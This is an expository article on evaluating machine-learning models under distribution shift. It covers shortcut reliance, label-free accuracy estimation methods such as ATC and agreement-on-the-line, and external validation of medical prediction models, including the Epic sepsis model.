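Testing a model on data from a new source should expose its reliance on a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on that data. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked this for models trained on SQuAD, a popular question collection, to answer questions by picking out a phrase from a text. They tested for five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question. To measure a model's reliance on a shortcut, they split held-out SQuAD questions into those the shortcut solves and those it doesn't, and computed how much lower the model's accuracy was on the second group.

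They then ranked the models by how much they relied on shortcuts and by accuracy on each of several tests, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 means that ranking the models from most to least accurate on a test gives the same order as ranking them from least to most reliant on shortcuts.

| Test | Correlation with freedom from shortcuts |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
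| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

Two of the five shifted tests were far worse guides than the in-distribution test. Part of the reason is that the collections share shortcuts. A model trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on the same shortcuts about five times as much as one trained on SQuAD. But shared shortcuts can't fully explain the result, because TriviaQA was also the best test for exposing them. The comparison probably makes SQuAD look slightly better than it is, since the researchers measured the shortcuts on SQuAD questions. It also covers only shortcuts that were already known.

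Passing one shifted test also doesn't mean passing the next. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another and tried them on seven shifted tests. A model with 30 billion parameters scored 96.1% on the in-distribution test, 86.0% on one shifted test and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers also tracked each model's scores during training and removed the part of each shifted score that the in-distribution score could predict. For the same two tests, what remained could rise together in one model and move in opposite directions in another. The models were small by current standards and had at most 128 training examples each. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found a similar problem with tests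 built to catch shortcuts, where the best correction methods on one test often do poorly on another.

Developers face this problem earlier, when they use held-out data to choose between versions of a model. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared methods for removing shortcuts from image classifiers under conditions they consider realistic for medicine, with little data and a very strong shortcut. They also left the shortcut in the validation data, as would happen if a hospital split its own records. A model that relies on the shortcut gets a high validation score, which overstates how well it will do once the shortcut stops working.

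Scoring the exceptions separately would help, but there were so few of them that Delzer and Bender found the choice of model and settings unreliable. For example, if the validation data contain five exceptions, a model that gets 80% of such cases right will get all five right about a third of the time, and a model that gets only half right will get at least four of the five right about a fifth of the time.

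### Using a test score somewhere else

An in-distribution test is a reasonable guide for choosing between models when their scores are far apart, but a poor one when they are close. D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty copies of one network, and their scores were almost identical on the usual test but spread out on pixelated pictures. The reversals that Teney and colleagues found also involve small differences in score. In such cases, scores on several shifted tests are more useful than a more precise score on the original one.

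Accuracy carries over to a new test set much less well than the ranking of models does. According to the line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNet, a model that scores 80% on the original test should score about 69% on the matched version of the new one. But they could fit that line only after labelling the new pictures, and the same model would probably have scored above 80% on the version with the easiest pictures. If a buyer requires 95% accuracy, a published score isn't enough to show whether a model meets the requirement, so someone has to label cases from the place where it will be used.

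Even those labels may not reveal a failing group. If the group makes up 2% of a sample of 1,000 cases, only 20 cases come from it. A model that is right on 60% of the group could easily score from 40% to 80% on those 20, and the overall accuracy would change by less than half a percentage point. To measure the group properly, the evaluator has to collect extra cases from it, which is possible only if somebody already suspects that the model fails on that group.

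## Estimates of accuracy made without labels

A system in use keeps receiving new inputs, but people have to supply the correct answers, and in medicine those people have to be specialists. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate a model's accuracy on new inputs from its outputs alone. Most of these methods start from the model's confidence, which is often too high after a shift, so they need to correct it.

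### From confidence to an estimate

Suppose a model gets 90% of its validation cases right, with an average confidence of 95%. An evaluator then runs it on 1,000 new, unlabeled cases, and its average confidence is 91%.

The simplest estimate of the new accuracy is the *average confidence*, 91%. But the model was already 5 points overconfident on the validation cases, so this estimate is probably too high.

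In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) proposed the *difference of confidences*, a method that corrects for a model's known overconfidence. If the model's average confidence falls by 4 points on the new data, the method subtracts 4 points from its validation accuracy. In a second version, the researchers used labelled examples of other shifts to learn how much accuracy a model loses for each point its confidence falls.

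*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced *average thresholded confidence* (ATC). The evaluator chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of validation cases above it equals the validation accuracy, here 90%. The estimated accuracy on new data is the share of new cases above the same threshold, here 84%. The estimate is correct when as many wrong answers fall above the threshold as right answers fall below it, because the mistakes cancel even if the threshold doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

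| Method | Calculation | Estimate | Correct only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 91% | 91% | average confidence equals accuracy on the new data |
| Difference of confidences | 90 − (95 − 91) | 86% | the model is still overconfident by exactly 5 points |
| ATC | share above the threshold | 84% | wrong answers above the threshold still equal right answers below it |

Now suppose the true accuracy is 70%. The table below shows how this can happen. Both versions of the new data have 840 cases above the threshold and 160 below it.

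| Per 1,000 cases | Right, above | Wrong, above | Right, below | Wrong, below | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 860 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 90% |
| New data, version A | 780 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 84% |
| New data, version B | 640 | 200 | 60 | 100 | 70% |

The model makes 140 more mistakes in version B than in version A, all with high confidence. The inputs, answers and confidences can be identical in the two versions, and if they are, each method gives the same estimate for both. ATC's estimate is exactly right in version A and 14 points too high in version B. In version B, the estimate from the difference of confidences is 16 points too high, and the estimate from average confidence is 21 points too high.

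In the first section's worked example, average confidence stayed the same while accuracy fell, so the difference of confidences would have estimated no drop. ATC would also have estimated no drop if confidence had the same distribution on common and rare cases.

### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues proved that this problem extends beyond estimates based on confidence. Suppose an evaluator knows the exact distributions of the training data and the new inputs. If two different sets of probabilities for the right answers, $p(y|x)$, are both consistent with this knowledge, then the evaluator can't determine the accuracy of at least one classifier on the new inputs.

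The proof constructs such a classifier for a yes-or-no question. On every input where the two possibilities differ, the classifier gives the answer that is more likely under the second than under the first, so it makes more errors if the first is true. The evaluator sees the same data in both cases, so any method must return the same estimate, which is wrong in at least one of them.

An assumption about the shift can rule out one of the possibilities, but the evaluator has to choose the right assumption. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with covariate shift and label shift. The same problem arises in a simple medical example where half of the patients in a validation set are ill. A sign appears on the scans of 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, and a model predicts illness whenever the sign is present. The sign appears on the scans of 60% of patients overall, and the model is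 right for 80% of patients. At a new hospital, the sign appears on the scans of only 42% of patients.

If this is a covariate shift, a patient with the sign still has a 75% chance of being ill, and a patient without it an 87.5% chance of being healthy. The accuracy is then 0.42 × 75% + 0.58 × 87.5% = 82%. If it is a label shift, the sign is still present in 90% of ill and 30% of healthy patients, so only 20% of patients are now ill. The accuracy is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 70% = 74%. Importance weighting gives the right answer under covariate shift, and a similar weighting by diagnosis does so under label shift. But the hospital can't tell from the scans alone which weighting to use, or even whether the model has become more or less accurate.

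The theorem concerns classifiers in general, so an assumption about how a particular kind of classifier behaves can also make estimation possible.

### Agreement between models

*Agreement-on-the-Line* uses an assumption of this kind about neural networks. Miller and colleagues had found that models' accuracies before and after a shift often lie close to a line, but drawing that line takes labels. The paper's discovery is that the rate at which two networks give the same answer often follows nearly the same line, and counting matching answers takes no labels. The procedure is as follows:

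1. Take several networks trained on the same data. For each pair, compute how often their answers match on the validation inputs and on the new inputs.
2. Transform these rates with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal curve, and fit a line with slope $a$ and intercept $b$.
3. Apply the line to each network's validation accuracy: $\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{validation accuracy}) + b$.

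For the remade CIFAR-10 test, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A network with 95% validation accuracy should therefore score 88.6% on the new pictures. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9%.

A refined version also uses the agreement between the network being evaluated and each of the others. On the remade CIFAR-10 test, its estimates were off by 1.1 points on average, compared with 1.2 for ATC, 3.9 for the difference of confidences and 4.5 for average confidence. Evaluators with only one network can use copies saved during its training, though the estimates are slightly worse.

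An evaluator can also tell when the method may be unreliable by checking whether the agreement rates lie on a line. On the remade tests and the satellite images, the line explained at least 99% of the variation in agreement. It explained only 23% on the tumour slides and 42% on the wildlife photographs. These were also the only two datasets in the comparison where the true accuracies didn't follow a line well, and the method's estimates were off by about 5 points. ATC, which has no such check, was off by 12 points on both.

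But nothing guarantees that accuracy follows the line whenever agreement does. The match held for neural networks and failed for other types of classifier, and nobody has a full explanation for it. As with ensembles, networks that share a shortcut would probably agree on the same wrong answers. And if the right answers changed while the inputs stayed the same, agreement would not change.

### How far off the estimates are

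Guillory and colleagues tested twelve ImageNet models on newly collected photographs, video frames, sketches and artistic pictures. Estimates that assumed accuracy hadn't changed were off by 23 points on average. The average error fell to 9.2 points with average confidence, 7.2 with the plain difference of confidences, and 5.0 with the version fitted to labelled shifts. The researchers had fitted that version on artificial distortions such as blur, so the fit carried over to quite different pictures.

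The researchers also tried several measures of how far the new inputs are from the old ones, but these did not work as well on natural shifts as on artificial distortions. One of them, the *Fréchet distance*, compares the averages and spreads of a network's internal features. On new types of artificial distortion, it predicted accuracy as well as the difference of confidences did, with an error of 3.9 points. On the natural shifts, it did worse than average confidence, which needs no fitting. An estimator that does well on blurred test pictures may therefore be poor on pictures from a new source.

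Guillory and colleagues also tested these estimates on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because an image classifier got them wrong. Average confidence was off by 48 points, and the fitted version of the difference of confidences was off by 39, or 29 after the researchers refitted it on natural shifts. Images in real use are rarely selected for a model's mistakes, but the test shows how far off the estimates can be when many of the new mistakes are confident.

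Garg and colleagues compared more methods on more data. Their tests include categories whose members change between training and use, as when a model learns "dog" from some breeds and is then tested on others. The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points, after temperature scaling on validation data. In the disagreement column, the estimated error rate is how often two networks trained with different random seeds give different answers.

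| New data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images, later years and other regions | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

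ATC was the best method in every row, but an error of 18 points is too large for most decisions. Labelled examples of other shifts didn't solve the problem of new kinds of living things either. When the researchers fitted the difference of confidences to labelled shifts with familiar kinds, its error on new kinds fell from 24 to 13 points, which was still higher than ATC's error without fitting.

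### Shortcuts and ODP-Bench

ATC can still work when a classifier relies on a shortcut. Garg and colleagues proved this for the simple classifier that Nagarajan and colleagues studied, which adds up evidence from an animal's shape and background. Suppose the evidence from shape is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the background adds 0.3 if it is usual and subtracts 0.3 if it isn't. The classifier is wrong when the total is negative, which happens for 30% of animals on unusual backgrounds and for none on usual ones.

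If ATC's threshold is at a total of 0.15 in either direction, 30% of the animals on unusual backgrounds have totals within that range, and none of the others do. The estimated error therefore equals the true error, whatever the mix of backgrounds. ATC counts the most confident half of the errors as correct, but it also counts an equal number of correct answers as errors, so the two mistakes cancel out.

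This balance depends on the evidence from shape staying the same. If fog limits that evidence to between 0 and 0.4, the classifier is wrong on 75% of animals on unusual backgrounds, but only 62.5% fall within the threshold. ATC then estimates an accuracy of 37.5% on these animals, when the true accuracy is 25%.

In real data, a strong shortcut often makes accuracy estimates useless. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten estimation methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they ranked the models by estimated accuracy and by true accuracy, and counted a method as effective if the correlation between the two rankings was above 0.7.

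| Dataset | What changes | ATC | Agreement on the line | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | artificial distortions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ | backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | new photographs | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| iWildCam | wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | hospitals | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Waterbirds | only waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
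| CelebA | only blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| CheXpert | only ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods did best on artificial distortions, which earlier papers had mostly used to test them. In the last three rows, the test set contains only the group on which models usually do worst. Models trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, learn to associate blond hair with women. They tend to classify blond men as "not blond" with high confidence, so for these pictures higher confidence can mean lower accuracy.

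Yu and colleagues checked whether narrow groups alone cause the failure by testing five methods separately on each of the seven categories in a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. These categories have no strong shortcut, and the correlations averaged between 0.64 and 0.79. This supports their explanation, though the comparison uses different pictures, so the shortcut is not the only thing that changed.

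Part of the failure also comes from the design of the tests. The COT method compares the mix of answers a model gives with the mix of correct answers in the validation data. On a test set of only waterbirds, a perfect model gives only one answer, which COT probably counts as evidence of error. COT's correlation on that set was −0.96. The thirty models for each of these datasets come from only six starting points, with five random seeds each, so the individual correlations are imprecise.

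These correlations measure whether a method ranks models correctly, not how far off its estimates are. A method that overestimates every model's accuracy by 20 points can still have a correlation of 1. Conversely, *Agreement-on-the-Line* reports an average error of only 5.5 points on Camelyon17, where ODP-Bench, using different models, found a correlation of −0.64. Correlation is the relevant test for someone choosing between models, but someone who wants to know whether a model is 90% accurate needs to know the size of the method's errors.

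### Rare diagnoses in medical images

A different bias arises when some answers are much more common than others. For example, a model for skin images might label 900 of 1,000 validation images "harmless", with 97% confidence and 95% accuracy, and the other 100 "cancer", with 62% confidence and 80% accuracy. Its overall confidence and accuracy are both 93.5%, so its confidence seems to need no correction. At a clinic where it labels 40% of images "cancer", its average confidence is 83%. If each label is as accurate as before, the true accuracy is 89%, so using average confidence as the estimate gives a figure 6 points too low.

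*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a tool called MOVAL, which sets a separate temperature, confidence correction or threshold for each answer a model can give. In the example, MOVAL would lower the confidence in "harmless" to 95% and raise the confidence in "cancer" to 80%, and the accuracy estimate for the clinic would be 89%.

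Tests of MOVAL used two sets of everyday pictures, with some categories made rare, and skin images from seven institutions that supplied no training data. Separate thresholds cut ATC's average error from 4.4 points to 3.5. A combination of several estimators averaged 3.1 points of error, against 4.9 for the best existing method. Of the 197 shifts tested, 190 were artificial distortions of the everyday pictures, and only the seven skin collections were real changes of source.

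A model can score 99% accuracy by never reporting a disease that 1% of patients have, so overall accuracy is often not what a doctor needs. MOVAL therefore also estimates *sensitivity*, the share of true cases of a condition that the model finds. Its sensitivity estimates were off by an average of 15.8 percentage points, down from 19.4. An error of about that size would be estimating 86% for a model that finds 70% of cancers. The correction also helped only a little when the new pictures came entirely from the two rarest of ten categories, reducing the error in estimated accuracy from 27.0 to 21.7 points.

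Li and colleagues designed MOVAL for changes of scanner, imaging protocol or site that leave the relation between confidence and correctness largely unchanged. They describe this condition as an assumption, and advise users who expect a more severe shift to check a small labelled sample.

### More information than confidence

Some recent methods try to use information in a model's outputs that its average confidence leaves out. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) consider both confidence and how widely a model spreads its answers over the categories. If a model is certain about each of 100 pictures, its average confidence is 100% whether it answers "cat" for half of them or for all of them. The researchers' preferred measure, the *nuclear norm* of the table of predicted probabilities, is 1 for the even split and 0.71 if every answer is "cat".

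This can expose a model that has collapsed onto a few answers. But it also penalises a perfect model if all the new pictures show cats. The researchers acknowledge that such methods can fail when the classes are very unbalanced. They found the nuclear norm to be the most reliable of the measures they compared. In ODP-Bench, however, its correlation was only 0.26 on ImageNet-V2, where ATC and agreement on the line had almost perfect correlations, and −0.78 on the dataset of toxic comments.

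*ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) estimates accuracy from the class scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. Softmax discards some information, since scores of 2 and 0 give the same 88% confidence as scores of 12 and 10. ALSA places a set of reference points among the scores of the validation cases and learns whether answers near each point tend to be right or wrong. It then uses these points to estimate the chance that each new answer is right, and averages those chances.

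On Amazon reviews from new groups of reviewers, ALSA's estimates were off by about 1 point, compared with nearly 6 for ATC. On distorted CIFAR-10 pictures, ATC was off by 2.3 points, and two versions of ALSA were off by 4.2 and 5.1. On another remade CIFAR-10 test, the two versions were off by 0.6 and 4.2 points, and an evaluator without labels couldn't have known which to use. ALSA also discards some information because it compares only the direction of the score vectors. It treats scores of 2 and 0 the same as scores of 20 and 0, although the confidence is 88% for the first pair and almost 100% for the second.

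The methods described so far use only the outputs of the model under test. FRAP, introduced by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, also uses the outputs of CLIP, a general model trained on a very large number of captioned pictures. FRAP first adjusts CLIP's temperature to bring its probabilities as close as possible to the tested model's. For each picture, it then mixes the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model. Finally, it measures how closely the tested model's probabilities match the mixture and, like ATC, counts the pictures that score above a threshold.

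Suppose the tested model predicts "landbird" for two pictures, each with 99% confidence. For the first, CLIP also predicts "landbird", with 90% confidence, and the match is 0.94. For the second, CLIP predicts "waterbird" with 90% confidence, and the match is 0.56, so the picture may fall below the threshold and count as an error. ATC would treat the two pictures alike. An outside model can therefore help detect a confident mistake if it doesn't make the same one.

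FRAP's average error over 18 sets of tests was 6.5 points, compared with 6.7 for an improved version of COT, 8.5 for ATC and 12.3 for average confidence. FRAP had the lowest error in 6 of the 18 sets, and results varied widely between sets. On natural variants of CIFAR-10, FRAP was off by 2 points and ATC by 12, but on handwritten digits FRAP was off by 12 and average confidence by only 2.

Replacing CLIP with random probabilities raised the average error only to 8.1 points, still slightly below ATC's, so information from CLIP accounts for only part of FRAP's performance. Treating CLIP's answers as correct gave a larger error of 10.3 points.

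With another general model, SigLIP, the error was 7.3 points when FRAP adjusted the temperature and 5.7 with a fixed temperature. Matching the outside model's confidence to that of the tested model may therefore increase the error, possibly because it passes on some of the tested model's overconfidence. The papers use different models and test data, so their results don't establish whether an outside model helps more than the extra information in ALSA or MOVAL.

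### Using an estimate

An estimate well below the validation accuracy is a good reason to check the model. It can be a false alarm, as at the skin clinic, but checking does little harm compared with missing a real drop. A high estimate is much weaker evidence, because a model that makes confident mistakes also produces high estimates. It deserves some trust when the method has a good record on the kind of change involved, such as mild distortions or new photographs of familiar things. For a new group of patients, or after a change in how doctors define a disease, it may only reflect the model's overconfidence.

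Using several methods doesn't help much if they all rely on the same confidences. In version B of the invented data, the estimates ranged from 84% to 91%, so an evaluator might have thought 84% was cautious. Agreement between models and a second opinion from outside add information that the tested model's confidence doesn't contain, but they fail when the other models make the same mistakes.

The quickest way to tell version A from version B is to label a random sample of the 840 cases above the threshold, which ATC counts as correct. The model gets 7% of these cases wrong in version A and 24% in version B, so a sample of 50 should contain about 4 errors in version A and about 12 in version B.

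## Validation studies in hospitals

Amodei and colleagues' first example of harm was a confident but wrong medical diagnosis. Medicine is a good field in which to look for such errors because researchers have long tested its prediction models at hospitals that had no part in building them.

*Internal validation* tests a model on held-back patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data, so it is an in-distribution test. *External validation* uses patients from somewhere else. Hospitals can differ in their mix of patients, the frequency of each disease, their scanners and their record systems, all at the same time. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* calls the resulting loss of performance "an expected consequence of dataset shift".

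### Pneumonia, and which hospital took the X-ray

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). The researchers trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The table gives each model's AUC on held-out images.

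| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The two networks each trained at one hospital did worse at the other. More surprisingly, the network trained on data from both (bottom row) scored 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the same images when the researchers scored each hospital separately.

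The AUC measures how often a model ranks an ill patient above a healthy one, whichever hospitals they come from. In nearly three quarters of the pairs in the pooled test, the ill patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. A model can rank all of these pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues found that a rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to recognise the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right helped, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

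To test whether networks use this shortcut, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.739 on the internal test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641, so a developer who looked only at the internal test would have preferred the model that did worse in Indiana.

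The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia. The network trained on data from both hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana of the three in the table, so pooling the data didn't obviously harm its performance there. But its internal AUC of 0.931 overestimated how well it would do in Indiana.

The networks' confidence was also unreliable at the other hospital. Zech and colleagues plotted actual pneumonia rates against predicted ones, where a slope of 1 is ideal. For the Mount Sinai network tested at NIH, the slope was 0.047, so when predicted risk rose by 10 percentage points, actual risk rose by only about half a point. For the NIH network tested at Mount Sinai, the slope was 10.4, so the network greatly understated the risk. Much of this probably comes from the difference in pneumonia rates, as in the August and January example of label shift. Some may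 come from the labeling, since a Mount Sinai X-ray counted as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

### COVID-19 X-rays from two sources

In 2020, many groups published models that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Their positive and negative images often came from different sources, so a model could predict the diagnosis from any difference between the sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model. They took 408 positive images from a public collection gathered from scientific papers and websites, and took their negative images from NIH's collection of 112,120 images.

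The model did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained models on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because both classes came from the same region. Those models also did well on held-out images from their own source and badly on images from elsewhere. The gap remained when the researchers used simpler networks, and when they counted a Spanish patient as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on the image. The second result makes it unlikely that a different definition of the disease explains the drop.

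The researchers also edited images to see what changed the model's output. In one test, they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. For the negative X-ray, the log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. An increase that large would raise a predicted risk of 0.01% to 99%, though the edit changed nothing in the lungs. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. One pair doesn't establish the typical size of the effect, but it shows that a shortcut can move a model's prediction from near-certainty in one answer to near-certainty in the other.

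External validation doesn't always expose shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at new hospitals as well as the ones they were trained on. If men are more likely to be ill at both the training hospital and the new one, a model that relies on sex will do fairly well at both. Štefánik and colleagues found the same problem with question datasets that share shortcuts.

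Janizek told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that changing the network's design had made little difference, while better data had made a lot. A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, supports the point about data. It found that image contrast and sharpness revealed the diagnosis in a popular dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. But one of those three comes from the same Spanish project that supplied positive images to DeGrave and colleagues, so a dataset free of these two shortcuts may still contain others.

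### The Epic sepsis model

Unlike these X-ray models, which were research projects, the Epic Sepsis Model was in use at hundreds of American hospitals when outside researchers tested it. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes.

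In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the university's own hospital. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the model's AUC as 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 67% of these cases. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

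Part of the difference between 0.76 and 0.63 comes from how the two evaluations were done rather than from moving to a new hospital. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a stricter clinical definition and left out scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that doesn't matter to patients.

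Epic responded in a statement reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. It said that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that Michigan's alert threshold was low and suited to a team that wants to flag more patients. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more cases. It would not have changed the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

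A later study, reported in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024), found that the model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment. A model whose score rises mainly because doctors have begun treatment can look accurate where doctors are alert, yet add nothing to what they know. Results elsewhere varied, with AUCs in external validations ranging from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

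Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new version uses a different algorithm and a clinical definition of sepsis, and is trained on each hospital's own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems.

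| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The old version, run silently on the same patients, had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version had a higher AUC at every site. But even after local training, scores were not comparable between hospitals. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The bottom row counts patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, without a blood count. Epic advises against relying on the score in these cases, which made up almost a third of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

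By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Whether confidence survives the move

Medical researchers often summarise overconfidence with a *calibration slope*. They take each patient's predicted risk $\hat p$ and fit the equation

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a+b\,\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p},$$

where $p$ is the actual risk and $b$ is the slope. Perfect calibration means $a=0$ and $b=1$. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme in both directions. With $a=0$ and $b=0.634$, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of 80%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 20%.

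*Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a 2026 study, tested a model that predicts which patients will need a long stay in intensive care after heart bypass surgery. On internal patients, the model had an AUC of 0.774 and a calibration slope of 0.973, close to the ideal of 1. On 5,972 patients from other hospitals, the AUC fell to 0.645 and the slope to 0.634, which shows that the model was overconfident. Amodei and colleagues described this combination of worse performance and overconfidence, and the study measured both on the same patients.

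Overconfidence at a new hospital isn't inevitable. Another 2026 study, *An interpretable machine learning model for predicting postoperative hypotension*, tested a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure after surgery on 2,156 patients at a second hospital. The AUC was 0.822, compared with 0.847 at the first hospital, and the calibration slope was 0.95.

A model can also rank patients from other hospitals well while giving less reliable probabilities. *Enhancing decision-making in glioblastoma surgery through an explainable human-AI collaboration* describes a model that predicts how much of a brain tumour surgeons will be able to remove. It ranked 174 outside patients about as well as internal ones, but was overconfident when it predicted complete removal. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* found that models trained at single hospitals ranked outside patients about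 as well as their own, but their risk estimates could be wrong for particular groups of patients. *Differentiating Fat-Poor Angiomyolipoma from Renal Cell Carcinoma Using Contrast-Enhanced CT* describes a model that distinguishes two kinds of kidney tumour on scans. At an outside hospital, it still had an AUC of 0.803, but its calibration slope was below 1, which indicates that its predictions were too extreme.

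In some fields, even a model's ranking of cases can easily fail on outside data. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*, nine deep networks that detect heart murmurs had similar internal AUCs, from 0.82 to 0.90, but their performance differed widely on outside recordings, much like that of D'Amour and colleagues' fifty image classifiers. Two simpler models did worse than guessing on one outside dataset, with AUCs of 0.31 and 0.32.

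Nobody picked these studies to be representative, so they can't tell us how often overconfidence appears at a new hospital.

### A product that gives only yes or no

Hospitals can't check the calibration of some commercial systems. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested hChestXR, a product certified for sale in Europe, on 940 patients at three hospitals in Turkey and one in Bulgaria. The software looks for seven findings on a chest X-ray, and radiologists used CT scans to determine which findings each patient had.

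The system found 91% of fractures but only 64% of cases of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. When it reported a nodule or mass, it was wrong 56.5% of the time. When it reported consolidation, a clouding of the lung that often indicates pneumonia, it was right between 7% and 72% of the time, depending on the hospital.

Much of that range could arise even if the software performed the same at every hospital, because consolidation was present in 4.7% of patients at one hospital and 27.8% at another. If the system had matched its overall rates at both, finding 77% of cases and correctly clearing 82% of other patients, about 17% of its reports of consolidation would have been right at the first hospital and 62% at the second.

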